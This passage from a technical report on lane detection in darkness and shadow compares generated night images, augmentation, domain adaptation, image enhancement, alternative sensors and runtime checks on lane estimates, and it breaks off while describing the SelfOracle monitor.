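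| Ratio | Normal | Night | Shadow | False lines at crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 2,385 |
| 0.5 | 91.9 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 2,739 |
| 1 | 91.8 | 69.4 | 76.2 | 2,346 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 2,622 |
| 4 | 91.5 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 2,738 |

Across the five ratios, the night score stays between 68.7% and 69.7%, above the original 67.1%. The shadow score varies between 70.1% and 76.2% with no clear trend, and at the lowest ratio it is worse than without generated images. The average gain over the five ratios is 2.3 points at night, the same as the published result, but only 1.6 points in shadow, a third of the published 4.9. The night gain is therefore probably real, but much of the shadow gain is probably due to chance.

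The number of false lines at crossroads rose at every ratio, by 7% to 25%. A team should watch for this increase, because it doesn't show up in the scores for normal scenes.

Liu and colleagues also compared 13,000 generated images with 13,000 real low-light ones as training sets. The network learned faster from the generated images but overfitted sooner. They take this as a sign that the generated images are easier to understand, but it could equally mean that those images vary less. In that case, generated images can supplement real night images but not replace them.

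*Lane Detection Based on CycleGAN and Feature Fusion in Challenging Scenes* (2025) argues that adding converted images has only a limited effect. Its detector instead uses features from inside the CycleGAN generators, which raised F1 by 1 to 3.3%. The drawback is that the car has to run a generator on every frame. The image enhancement in the next section also adds computation to every frame.

There is also a much simpler conversion. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Correlation Distillation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Nighttime Semantic Segmentation*, first match the colours of a daytime image to those of a night image. For lightness and each of two colour channels, the usual formula is

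new value = (old value − day mean) · (night spread / day spread) + night mean

where the spread is the standard deviation. This needs no training and cannot move a lane line. It also cannot add headlights or streetlights, so the result still looks quite different from a real night scene, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Generating night scenes with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in small steps. HG-Lane, the method that Zhao and colleagues published in March 2026, controls these steps so that the lane lines stay in place:

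1. Software makes three black-and-white drawings from the daytime image. One shows the labelled lane lines as strips (A), one shows the pixels with the colour of lane paint (M) and one shows all sharp edges (E).
2. It combines them as (A and M) or E. The label of a dashed line is continuous, so the colour condition keeps the gaps between the dashes.
3. The diffusion model adds noise to the daytime image and removes it again. ControlNet, an add-on network, guides the result towards the combined drawing, while a text prompt describes the desired scene.
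4. For night and dusk, a second pass changes the colours and lighting.

All the networks are pretrained, so a team doesn't have to train a generator. Changing the colours before applying the drawing, rather than after, reduced a detector's overall F1 score from 88.5% to 62.6%. Using edges without labels in the drawing lowered the score by just 1.7 points. But the edges include the outlines of daytime shadows, which the generator might turn into marks on the night road.

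Zhao and colleagues used this method to make the 30,000-image benchmark described in the third section. CLRNet is the only detector with published scores from before and after training on the generated images. After training on 3,500 images in each of the benchmark's six conditions, it scored 91.6% at night and 92.0% at dusk. These scores are 28.9 and 16.4 points higher than after training on the same total number of normal images. The published gains of 21.5 and 12.0 points are smaller because they are measured against CLRNet's scores after training on the smaller set of normal images.

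For other detectors, Zhao and colleagues give only the F1 scores after training, so their gains are unknown:

| Detector | Normal | Generated night | Generated dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFLD (ResNet-18) | 69.6 | 59.7 | 64.0 |
| SCNN (ResNet-34) | 75.9 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LaneATT (ResNet-18) | 81.8 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CLRNet (ResNet-18) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| CLRerNet | 92.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| GANet (ResNet-18) | 93.2 | 92.6 | 94.4 |

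The last four detectors are almost as good at night as in normal scenes, another sign that the generated night images are easier than real ones. The generated images have the same lane layouts as the normal ones, and the generator kept the lines visible.

Surprisingly, CLRNet's score in normal scenes also rose, to 91.6%, even though it was trained on only a sixth as many normal images. This may be because different versions of the same scene ended up in both the training and test sets, and a team that uses the benchmark should rule this out.

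The small test on real images is more informative. Training on the generated images raised CLRNet's score on 200 real dusk images from 20.8% to 69.3%, and its score on real night images also improved greatly (see the third section). But across all the real images, including those with snow, rain and fog, F1 rose by 15.5 points at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and by only 5.9 points, to 27.5%, at 0.75. By the formula in the third section, the stricter threshold allows parallel lines to be about 4 pixels apart instead of 10. The network found many more lines, but it placed most of them too inaccurately for precise steering.

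Pedestrian detection is a useful guide to mixing real and generated images. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), researchers trained a detector on generated night images and added 20% as many real ones. It matched the same detector trained on the full set of real images. A second detector came close with 5%. Lane detection requires more exact positions than pedestrian detection, so a lane detector may need a larger share of real images.

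### Pasting in regions that misled the network

Random augmentation spends most of its effort on images that the network already handles well. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the parts of an image that mislead the network and paste them into other training images. Their method, attention area mixing, has five steps:

1. Select the hard images, on which the network's accuracy is below the average for the dataset.
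2. Compute an attention map for each, which shows how strongly the network responds to each part of the image, and blur it slightly.
3. Mark regions with attention above 0.6 as high and regions at or below 0.4 as low, and discard very small ones.
4. Compare the regions with the labelled lane lines. Keep those that overlap too little with the lines, and put the smallest possible rectangle around each.
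5. For every training image, pick one of these rectangles at random and blend it in. High-attention rectangles go into low-attention areas, and the reverse.

For example, if the network responds strongly to the shadow of a fence, that piece of shadow appears in many other images where the labels show no lane line, and the network gradually learns to ignore it. The rule for low-attention regions is harder to understand, because the obvious mistake there would be overlooking a real lane line, but the published formula keeps only regions that overlap little with the lines.

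Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LaneATT and UFLD, and it raised their accuracy on LanEvil++ by an average of 4.23 points. The other methods they tried, including colour changes, blended images and cut-out patches, raised it by 1.24 points on average. The disturbances had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by 4.9 points on average, so a gain of 4.23 would recover most of the loss.

These results call for caution because the training and test images come from the same simulator, and the average combines shadows with cracks, traffic and reflections. The average also doesn't show whether accuracy on undisturbed images changed. Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. LaneATT's F1 score is about 84% in a test of the method's settings but only 54% in the main results, even without disturbances. A team with a replay test could still try the idea with little effort, because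 it already has a list of failures. The team should take the pasted regions only from its training drives.

### Adapting to unlabelled night drives

Most fleets have far more night-driving images than they can label. In self-training, the network labels these images itself, keeps only its most confident predictions and trains on them as if they were correct. Li and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods can produce many false or missing lane lines. They adjusted the procedure for lane lines, which cover so few pixels that the background would otherwise dominate. Their version beat earlier adaptation methods by 8.8 points in accuracy on one dataset and 7.4 points in F1 on another.

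Even so, adapted detectors perform far worse than those trained with labels from the target dataset. Zhou, Feng and Li (2024), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Lane Detection via Contextual Contrast and Aggregation*, adapted a detector from TuSimple to CULane and reached an F1 score of 41.9%. Liu and colleagues' ERFNet scored 73.1% when trained with CULane's labels and no generated images.

Gebele, Stuhr and Haselberger (2022), in *CARLANE*, likewise found high rates of false and missed lines after adapting detectors from simulated to real images. *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023), which includes the same benchmark, describes the improvements from adaptation as slight but consistent. It adds that the real highway images, from TuSimple, vary little in weather and time of day, so they provide almost no evidence about night driving.

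A team that adapts a network from day to night with one camera has an easier task than the teams in these studies, who also changed the camera and the roads. Gao, Guo and colleagues show how to use this advantage, although they tested their method on labelling whole street scenes. They combined labelled daytime images from one dataset with unlabelled day and night images of the same places from another. From the unlabelled pairs, the network learns the effects of darkness separately from those of a different camera and city. A fleet that drives the same route by day and by night already collects such pairs.

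### Adapting in the car

A network can even go on learning while the car drives. Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, adapted UFLD after every frame by changing only its batch-normalisation layers. These layers keep the values inside the network in a steady range and contain about 1% of its parameters. For each value x, they compute

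x′ = (x − μ)/σ
x″ = γ·x′ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, which the method recalculates from the new images. It then adjusts γ and β to make the network's output more certain, by reducing the entropy

H = −Σ p·log p

where p is the probability that a lane line passes through each grid cell. On a small onboard computer, detection and adaptation together took less than 33 milliseconds per frame. The average accuracy was 92.2%, against 92.9% for a method that needed ten rounds of retraining, each longer than an hour. This test, too, went from simulated images to model cars and US highways, so it doesn't show that the method works at night.

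Lower entropy means more certainty, whether or not the network is right. If the network gives the edge of a shadow a probability of 60% and the real lane line 40%, the entropy is 0.67. Moving to 90% and 10% reduces it to 0.33, so the adaptation can strengthen the wrong answer. A lamp post's shadow that takes 2.3 seconds to pass would allow 69 updates, at 30 frames a second and one update per frame. The added confidence would also make the error harder to detect.

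Studies of other driving tasks confirm this danger. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that traditional methods of this kind become unstable as perception networks grow, and often make the networks worse. *TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that when conditions keep changing, a network's wrong labels build on one another and it forgets what it knew. After driving through a tunnel, a car could therefore perform worse in daylight than it did before. The TestDG method checks for sudden changes in confidence and keeps a summary of previous conditions, but the paper does not test it on lanes.

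Adapting a network in the car also undermines testing, because the adapted network is no longer the one that passed the tests. A team can avoid this by adapting it offline and retesting it before release.

### A recommended order of trial

1. Measure the spread between repeated training runs of the current network, as when comparing architectures. Use real validation drives for normal scenes, night and shadow, and count the false lines at crossroads.
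2. Draw the existing night images two to three times as often. Label several hundred more night and shadow frames from the car's own camera, taken from as many roads as possible.
3. Add darkening by multiplication, realistic noise and narrow drawn strips parallel to the lane. These take a few days of work at most.
4. If the network is still weak at night, generate about as many night images as there are real ones. Also try half and twice that number, and distrust a gain that appears at only one ratio.
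5. If shadows are still a problem, collect the regions that misled the network on training drives and paste them into other images.
6. Try self-training on unlabelled night drives last. Have a person check a sample of the network's own labels first, especially in frames with long shadows.

At each step, the team should reject a change that worsens performance on normal scenes by more than the spread between runs, or that adds many false lane lines. It should then run the best version through the closed-loop replay test.

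## Improving the image before it reaches the network

Besides retraining a network to cope with bad images, a team can give it better ones by changing how the camera captures the road or by processing each frame before the network receives it. A better camera can record lane paint that would otherwise be lost. Processing takes time on every frame and can only make recorded paint easier to find.

### Exposing for the road

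The simplest way to stop a bright sky from making the road too dark is to set the exposure using only the part of the image where the road usually is, with the brightest paint just below the top of the camera's range. In the second section's example, if sunlit paint has a value of 250 out of 255, sunlit asphalt has 63, shaded paint 31 and shaded asphalt 8, so paint and asphalt stay distinct in both sun and shade.

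*Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* presents a method that sets the exposure based on the strength of the edges in the image. The experiments covered five applications, including estimating a car's motion from video, but not lane detection. A shadow's edge can be stronger than a lane line's, so the method may set the exposure that shows the shadow best.

Researchers cannot evaluate an exposure controller on recorded images, because different settings would have produced different images. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* therefore tests its predictive controller on 18 real tunnel passages. For lane perception, a team could mount two cameras side by side, run a different controller on each, and compare the network's lane estimates.

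*Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* points out that even exposure methods designed for cars and robots use one setting for the whole frame. One setting may not be enough at a tunnel mouth. For example, sunlit paint may be 3,200 times as bright as asphalt inside the tunnel, a range of 70 decibels. If a 12-bit sensor records the sunlit paint at its maximum of 4,095, the tunnel's asphalt has a value of 1 and its paint 5, and noise can easily hide the difference between them.

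Many high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors solve this by combining a short and a long exposure. If the long exposure collects 16 times as much light, the tunnel's asphalt and paint rise to about 20 and 82, while the short one still captures the sunlit paint. If the two exposures happen at slightly different moments, a lane line can have a double edge in bends or on rough roads.

Networks usually take 8-bit images, so software has to compress the wider brightness range first, a step called tone mapping. A logarithmic curve suits lane paint because it turns equal brightness ratios into equal steps. If it spreads 120 decibels over 255 steps, paint four times as bright as asphalt is about 26 steps above it, whether in sun, shade or a tunnel. *ISP4ML* (2019) found that tone mapping made image classification more accurate, while traditional noise removal made almost no difference.

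### Near-infrared, thermal, event and lidar sensing

Other sensors avoid some of these problems, but one that detects pedestrians in the dark may not show lane paint well. The following comparison is based on how each sensor works, not on measured lane-detection scores.

Infrared lamps paired with a near-infrared camera can light the road farther ahead without dazzling other drivers. Road paint often contains glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, which makes the markings bright. By day the camera still records shadows, because sunlight also contains near-infrared light.

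A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it needs no light and is not affected by headlamp glare. But lane paint and the asphalt under it often have nearly the same temperature, so the line can be faint in the image. Shadows also cool the road, and the cool patch can remain after the shadow has moved.

An event camera reports only pixels whose brightness has changed by a set ratio, so it responds quickly and can handle the sudden changes in light at tunnel entrances and exits. But on a straight road, the sides of a continuous lane line hardly move in the image and trigger few events. The ends of dashes and the edges of shadows that cross the lane trigger more.

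Lidar can separate paint from asphalt in almost any light, as the third section explained, but its scan lines are sparse far ahead of the car. The car that recorded *DarkDriving* had a lidar with 128 channels covering 40 degrees vertically. If the channels are evenly spaced and the sensor is 2 metres above the road, neighbouring scan lines are 2.5 metres apart on the road at a distance of 30 metres and 10 metres apart at 60 metres, so whole lane dashes can fall between them.

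### The illumination-invariant image

An ordinary colour camera can also produce an image that changes little with the light. Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014), in *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, describe a method that needs only one number from the camera's data sheet. They model the response R of each colour channel i, which is most sensitive at wavelength λ_i, as

log R_i = log(G·L) + log(k·S_i / λ_i⁵) − c / (T·λ_i)

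The first term is the brightness of the light, where L is its intensity and G depends on the angle at which it strikes the surface. The second contains S_i, the share of light that the surface reflects at that wavelength. The third is the colour of the light, described by its colour temperature T, and k and c are physical constants. With blue as channel 1, green as 2 and red as 3, the illumination-invariant value is

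V = log R₂ − α·log R₁ − (1 − α)·log R₃

The brightness term is the same in all three channels, and the weights 1, −α and −(1 − α) add up to zero, so it cancels. The colour of the light cancels too if

1/λ₂ = α/λ₁ + (1 − α)/λ₃

For a camera whose sensitivity peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, α is 0.464. A search for the value that made daytime images most consistent gave about 0.49, close to the value calculated from the data sheet.

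The same cancellation also removes white lane lines. White paint that reflects four times as much light as grey asphalt in every channel adds log 4 to all three logarithms, and the weights cancel it. Yellow paint remains visible because it reflects less blue light than green or red. If it reflects 10% of blue light, 40% of green and 50% of red, its V is 0.52 higher than asphalt's, using natural logarithms.

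The method is more useful for finding a car's position from the whole scene. Maddern and colleagues report that adding invariant images to a greyscale system cut the probability of travelling 100 metres without a position fix from 40% to 5%. This result is weak evidence that the method helps detect lane lines, because white paint and asphalt don't differ in colour the way buildings and trees do.

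The model of the light fails at night. It assumes light close to the glow of a hot body, which a single temperature describes. Sunlight and skylight fit this assumption, but the light of sodium street lamps and white LED headlamps does not. Where several kinds of lamp light the road, their mixture also changes from pixel to pixel, so one value of α cannot cancel it. When Maddern and colleagues drove the same 670-metre loop once an hour for 24 hours, the invariant images were more consistent than ordinary ones by day but less consistent at night.

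Noise is another problem in the dark. If each channel has a signal-to-noise ratio of r, the noise in V is about 1.2/r. At a ratio of 100 this is 0.012, but at a ratio of 3 it is 0.41, almost as large as the difference between yellow paint and asphalt. Clipped pixels cause errors even in daylight, because a channel stuck at its maximum no longer has the right ratio to the others. Maddern and colleagues found such errors mainly where bright sun meets deep shadow, so the transform can leave a false edge along the shadow boundary it is meant to remove. Software can avoid this by ignoring pixels with a clipped channel.

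### Removing shadows but keeping white paint

Maxwell, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Physics-based Removal of Shadows and Shading from Road Surfaces*, keep white paint visible by cancelling less. In their model, the sky lights every part of the road and the sun lights only some of it:

log pixel = log reflectance + log(sky + γ·sun)

Here γ is the share of the direct sunlight that reaches the surface, from 0 in full shade to 1 in full sun. Moving from shade to sun changes the logarithms of red, green and blue by the same amounts for every surface. These three changes define a direction in colour space, (r, g, b), scaled to length 1. The software removes only that direction with

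output = log B − b·(r·log R + g·log G + b·log B)

Skylight is bluer than sunlight, so moving from shade into sun raises red values more than blue ones. White paint raises red, green and blue values equally compared with asphalt, so part of its contrast remains.

The remaining contrast between paint and asphalt depends on the sky. By this formula, paint four times as bright as asphalt differs from it by 0.71 with the direction measured near a clear sunset, but by only 0.10 with the most neutral direction that the software accepts. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the output noise with the neutral direction is about 0.08, so a single pixel would no longer be enough to tell paint from asphalt reliably.

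To find the direction, the software looks for places where a shadow's edge crosses plain grey road and compares the pixels on either side. A filter carries the estimate over to frames without shadows. The camera must record values proportional to the light it receives, without clipping, sharpening or compression. Maxwell and colleagues judge the standard public driving datasets unsuitable for this reason, so a team would probably need to make its own recordings.

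They tested the method on lane paint, using 244 training and 60 test images from three American cities. The classifiers labelled each pixel as white paint or road. When a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) had to find 95% of the paint, its precision was 38% on ordinary images, meaning that most of the pixels it labelled as paint were road. On processed images, its precision was 99%. It needed only eight processed training images to outperform the same classifier trained on all 244 ordinary ones.

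A small neural network that took in patches of 11 × 11 pixels did much better with processed images, but a larger one that took in 41 × 41 pixels improved only slightly. Lane-line detectors are far larger and use the whole image, so they may gain less still. The test also left out kerbs, cars and everything else that was neither road nor white paint, and it used only daytime images. The researchers worked for a company with patents on the method. The test is strong evidence that shadow removal can preserve paint, but it doesn't show that a modern detector would place lane lines more accurately.

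Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, built invariance to lighting into the network's first layer, which detects edges at a scale learned in training. The best of five edge measures divides each change in brightness or colour by the local brightness, so the edge of a lane line is as strong in dim light as in bright, but it still responds to shadow edges. Three other measures ignore shadow edges but also miss edges between greys, which would include white paint on asphalt.

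The best layer raised the night-time score of a street-scene network trained only on daytime images from 34.1% to 41.6% average overlap with the labels. Methods that also used night images in training reached up to 49.4%. In a separate classification test on night images, fixed colour invariants, including that of Maddern and colleagues, scored 30% to 44%, while unprocessed images scored 48%. Removing the effect of the light therefore does not always help a network.

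### Brightening only the shaded parts

Another approach is to find the shaded areas and brighten them, but an error in the outline can create or hide a lane line. Suppose the software detects the shaded asphalt in the second section's example but misses the paint on it because the paint is brighter. Brightening the asphalt eightfold raises it from 1,000 to 8,000 lux while the paint stays at 4,000, so the white line becomes darker than the road. If the outline of a guard rail's shadow is off by four pixels 30 metres away, the software leaves a strip along the lane 12 centimetres wide, about the width of a painted line.

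*Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) presents SENA, a method for improving both sunny and night images before they reach the network. SENA marks pixels as shadow if they are darker than both the image's average and a fixed limit. It then brightens them, using a map based on local changes in the image, and corrects their colours. It needs no data about the camera.

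SENA had better averages than CLAHE, a common method that stretches contrast separately in small parts of the image, on four of six measures of image quality, but it also reduced contrast. The standard deviation of brightness on night drives was 22.9 with SENA and 50.7 with CLAHE. Low overall contrast may mean that lane lines are faint, but checking this would require measuring the contrast between paint and asphalt directly.

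Sabry and colleagues also trained a network to find the drivable area, using 990 mostly night-time images divided between training, validation and testing. Accuracy was 75.8% without processing, 71.1% with CLAHE and 79.5% with SENA. Average overlap with the labels rose by only one percentage point with SENA, from 55.0% to 56.0%. Sabry and colleagues describe training one network for each processing method but do not say whether they retrained the unprocessed baseline in the same way. Finding the road surface is also easier than finding a line on it.

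### Learned low-light enhancement

Learned enhancement uses a neural network to brighten dark images. Many methods treat an image as the reflectance of the surfaces multiplied by the light on them. The network estimates the light at each pixel, x, and divides by it:

enhanced image = image / x

If asphalt has a value of 0.02 and paint 0.08, dividing by an estimate of x = 0.1 raises them to 0.2 and 0.8. Their ratio is unchanged, and the noise is also multiplied by ten. Street lamps and headlights complicate this because they make parts of a night image too bright. *WTEFNet* (2025), an object detector for driver assistance, therefore uses several stages that also suppress over-exposure, though the paper notes that some regions often remain too dark or too bright.

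Enhancers trained for appearance learn to make an image look like a well-lit photograph. Joint training uses the detector's errors to adjust the enhancer as well as the detector, so the enhancer learns to bring out details that help detection. *You Only Need 90K Parameters to Adapt Light* (2022) reports that joint training improved object detection and street-scene labelling in low light. *STEPS* (2023) trains enhancement together with distance estimation, partly because enhancers trained on paired images inherit the biases of their datasets.

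*DarkDriving* shows that the appearance of an enhanced image can be a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. An automated car followed the same routes by day and by night on a closed test field, producing 9,538 day-night pairs of images taken from positions that match to within a few centimetres. *DarkDriving* then tests a car detector on the night images, with and without enhancement. The table shows average precision, in percent, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds.

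| Night images | General detector | Same detector after further training on *DarkDriving*'s daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Five of the six enhancers made the general detector's results worse. LLFormer raised the night images' similarity to the daytime ones from 6.6 to 23.0 decibels on a standard measure, but it halved the detector's score.

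SNR-Aware helped a great deal, especially for the detector with further daytime training, but the comparison favours it. *DarkDriving* trained SNR-Aware on night images from the test field, while the detector was trained only on daytime images. It also split the images from each pair of drives at random between the training and test sets, so the test images have close neighbours in the training set. *DarkDriving* did not test a detector trained on the same night images without enhancement.

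The night images may also be easier than those from normal traffic. The car drove at about 14 km/h, and its camera took fewer frames per second at night to allow longer exposures. At 90 km/h, the exposure would have to be about one-sixth as long to keep motion blur the same, which would make the image darker and noisier.

A test on another dataset, nuScenes, suggests that enhancing images can help a detector find more objects without locating them more accurately. SNR-Aware raised average precision for a camera-only 3D detector from 13.4% to 14.8%, but the average position error, which is what matters for lane centring, stayed at 0.79 metres.

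*IAF-Net* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines enhancement with depth measurements to find the road surface at night. The network brightens the image, averages it to get one brightness value b between 0 and 1, and uses b to set how much it relies on the camera and how much on the shape of the surfaces. Because it calculates b after the enhancement, an enhancer that made every scene equally bright would remove the information b is supposed to provide.

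On 805 night images, the network's best F1 score was 96.1%, compared with 93.5% for the best camera-only method. In a separate test with 40% of the training images, removing the enhancement lowered the score by 0.36 points, and removing the brightness-based weighting lowered it by 0.70. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. The depth measurements probably account for much of the advantage over camera-only methods. They would help little with lane lines, because paint is at most a few millimetres thick and follows the road's shape.

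None of the studies above tested these learned enhancers on lane detection. The closest evidence is the small gain from running a CycleGAN generator on every frame, described in the previous section. The aligned images in *DarkDriving* would allow a direct test if they had lane labels.

### Lost detail and useful processing

As the second section noted, no processing can separate paint from asphalt if both have a value of zero. More generally, a theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing an image cannot increase the information it contains about something else, such as the position of a lane line. An enhancer may still draw a convincing line in the black area, because it has learned what roads usually look like. *DarkDriving* reports that ControlNet, an image generator it tested as an enhancer, sometimes invented details. An invented line is more dangerous for steering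 than a missing one, because it does not prompt the software to hand control back to the driver.

Detail missing from an image has to come from another source, and *SafeDrive* (Mo and Sattar, 2018) takes it from earlier images of the same place. The software rebuilds the street in three dimensions from two clear images, works out the current camera's position and projects the old lane lines into its view. Mo and Sattar demonstrated this on images from which they had removed the markings by hand, and did not measure the accuracy of the projected lines. The method fails if road workers have moved the lines since the earlier drive.

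Processing can still help a network that makes poor use of the information it has. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, proved that in a simple two-class problem with equally many training examples of each class, a suitable processing step lowers the error for a training set of any finite size. When the training set is large, the benefit shrinks towards zero as more examples are added. They found a similar pattern when they removed noise from small photographs before classifying them.

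Enhancement should help more when the input images differ from the training images. A network trained on daytime images may fail on a dark image simply because the pixel values fall outside the range it was trained on, and brightening moves them back into that range. By the same reasoning, enhancement should help less once the network has trained on many dark images.

### The cost in time

Each processing step also delays the lane estimate. Maxwell and colleagues' final conversion takes less than 7 milliseconds for a one-megapixel image on a small onboard computer, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 17 centimetres. SENA takes 25 milliseconds for a 640 × 480 image on a laptop processor. If the time grows with the number of pixels, an image the size of CULane's would take about 79 milliseconds, during which the same car would travel 2 metres. Maxwell and colleagues also mention a shadow-removal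 network that is far too slow for driving, as it processes only three images a second on a powerful graphics card.

A short, constant delay does little harm by itself. With a heading error of 0.02 radians, the car drifts 4 centimetres in 79 milliseconds. But the Milan system described in the first section aimed for 100 cycles a second, which leaves 10 milliseconds for all the work in each cycle, and its network already used half of that. A varying delay is also harder for the controller to correct. De, Huang and colleagues name a high and varying workload as a general problem of steering by camera on small computers in *Hardware- and Situation-Aware Sensing for Robust Closed-Loop Control Systems*.

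### Comparing enhancement with retraining

To find out whether enhancement is worth its delay, a team should compare four versions of the same network:

| Version | Training images | Images in use |
|---|---|---|
| Current network | Current set | Unprocessed |
| Enhancement only | Current set | Enhanced |
| Retraining only | Current set plus dark images | Unprocessed |
| Both | Current set plus dark images, all enhanced | Enhanced |

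The comparison between the last two is decisive. If enhancement helps the current network but not the retrained one, it was only compensating for a lack of dark images in the training data, and retraining does that without adding any processing delay.

The comparison is fair only if both retrained versions have the same information. The version without the enhancer should also have access to any night images used to train the enhancer, with labels copied from the matching daytime images if the two are aligned. As in the earlier comparisons, the team should repeat each training run and split the images by drive. It should also try a larger network that takes as long to run as the enhancer and the original network together. A better detector can help more than a method designed for bad light. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* reports that LaneATT did better at night and in shadow than the detector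 that Liu and colleagues trained with generated night images.

Besides scoring each lighting subset, the team should check whether the enhancer or the network invents lane lines. The team can replace some lines in dark frames with nearby asphalt, including its noise, and count how often either one restores them. A restored line may be a reasonable inference when other lines still show the lane, so the team should also remove all the lines from some frames.

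The last test is the closed-loop replay, which should include the enhancer's measured delay. The simulator should enhance each recorded frame before re-projecting it, because re-projection smooths the noise and would make enhancement too easy. The team should leave the enhancer out and spend the time on more dark training images if enhancement reduces the largest deviation in bad light by no more than the spread between training runs, or if it makes steering worse in good light.

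## Detecting during driving that the estimate is unreliable

Even with good training images and a good camera, a lane-perception network will sometimes be wrong. A runtime monitor is software that checks the network's estimate while the car is driving and raises an alarm if the estimate is probably unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system was designed for the current driving conditions, some check whether the image resembles the training images, and some check whether the network's outputs or internal values look abnormal. The paper's own test was on runway detection for landing aircraft, but the same categories suit lane detection.

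### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

Most lane-line detectors give each line a confidence between 0 and 1, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when that confidence is low. This often works in the dark, because faint paint lowers the confidence and the detector then outputs few lines or none. It works less well with shadows, because the detector may give the sharp edge of a guard rail's shadow as much confidence as real paint.

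Many detectors compute the confidence from two raw scores, one for "lane" and one for "not lane":

confidence = exp(s_lane) / (exp(s_lane) + exp(s_not))

With scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so an unusual image can also produce high confidence.

Honda and Uchida (2023), in *CLRerNet*, measured how much inaccurate confidence scores reduce detection accuracy. They took the candidate lines from a trained CLRNet and replaced each line's confidence with its true overlap with the labels, without moving any line. The F1 score on CULane rose from 80.9% to 98.5%, which shows that the detector had nearly always found the right line but often gave a wrong one more confidence. In one of their example images, a confident line misses the real one while a candidate with low confidence lies close to it. They did not break down the results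 of this experiment by lighting.

A direct estimator gives no confidence at all unless its designers add one. They can train it to output a standard deviation σ with each estimate, using the loss

(true value − estimate)² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the estimate is wrong by 0.3 metres, the loss is 2.2 for σ = 0.1 and −0.7 for σ = 0.3, so training moves σ towards the typical error. The network learns this match only for the kinds of images in its training set.

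### Calibration for each kind of light

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the lines with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To check this, a team can group the detected lines by confidence and compute the share of correct lines in each group, separately for each lighting subset. For lines with a confidence of about 0.9, that share might be 90% in even daylight but only 70% in shadow. An alarm threshold based on the daylight figure would then miss many errors in shadow.

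If the network predicts uncertainty in metres, the team can check it by grouping lane points by predicted σ and comparing σ with the actual error in each group. *Semi-Local 3D Lane Detection and Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) reports an average difference of 11% on a similar measure. The predicted uncertainty grew in sharp bends, at long distances and where something hid the line. The published figure does not show whether it also grew in the dark.

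A confidence correction fitted on daytime images may not work in other light. Wu and colleagues found that both corrections they tried did worse at night than the uncorrected confidence, and suggest that the corrections overfitted the daytime images.

The team could fit a separate correction for each kind of light, but the car must then select the right one. The camera's shutter time and gain indicate how dark the road is but not whether a shadow lies along the lane, so in daylight the safer choice is the correction fitted on shadow images.

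### Checking the lane against other evidence

Checking the lane's width takes little computation and can reveal a false line. The false shadow line in the second section's example moved the estimated centre by 0.4 metres, but it also narrowed the estimated lane from 3.5 to 2.7 metres. If the monitor accepts only widths within 0.3 metres of the recent average, one false line can move the centre by at most 0.15 metres without an alarm. The check fails if both detected lines move the same way, for example if the detector also mistakes the road's edge for the right line. It also raises false alarms where lanes widen or split.

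Comparing successive frames reveals sudden errors. At 25 metres per second and 20 frames a second, a car pointing one degree off the lane's direction moves sideways by 2 centimetres between frames, so a jump of 40 centimetres must be an error in one of the frames. A shadow that converges with the lane line at one degree is harder to detect because it moves the estimated centre by only about 1 centimetre per frame, but after two seconds the estimate is wrong by 0.44 metres. On a straight road, the monitor can compare the estimate with the sideways movement computed from the wheel sensors and a gyroscope. If the direction they give is wrong by 0.2 degrees, the computed movement is wrong by 0.17 metres over the same distance, which is small enough for the monitor to detect the error caused by the shadow.

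In bends, this comparison also needs the curvature of the road, which a map can provide even if the car's position isn't known to the centimetre. The path of the car ahead is another clue, particularly at night, when its tail lights are visible beyond the range of the headlights. That car may be changing lanes or cutting a corner, so if its path disagrees with the estimate, the estimate is suspect but not necessarily wrong.

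A second network can provide a further check. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *DRIVE Labs* describes how NVIDIA combined three path-detecting networks and, optionally, a detailed map, and treated agreement between them as grounds for high confidence. The developers call the networks largely independent because they differ in training data, architecture and output. But networks that share a camera receive the same over-exposed frames, and the same shadow might mislead all of them at once.

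### SelfOracle, a detector of unfamiliar images

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor that examines only the camera image. It works in four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains on images from normal drives.
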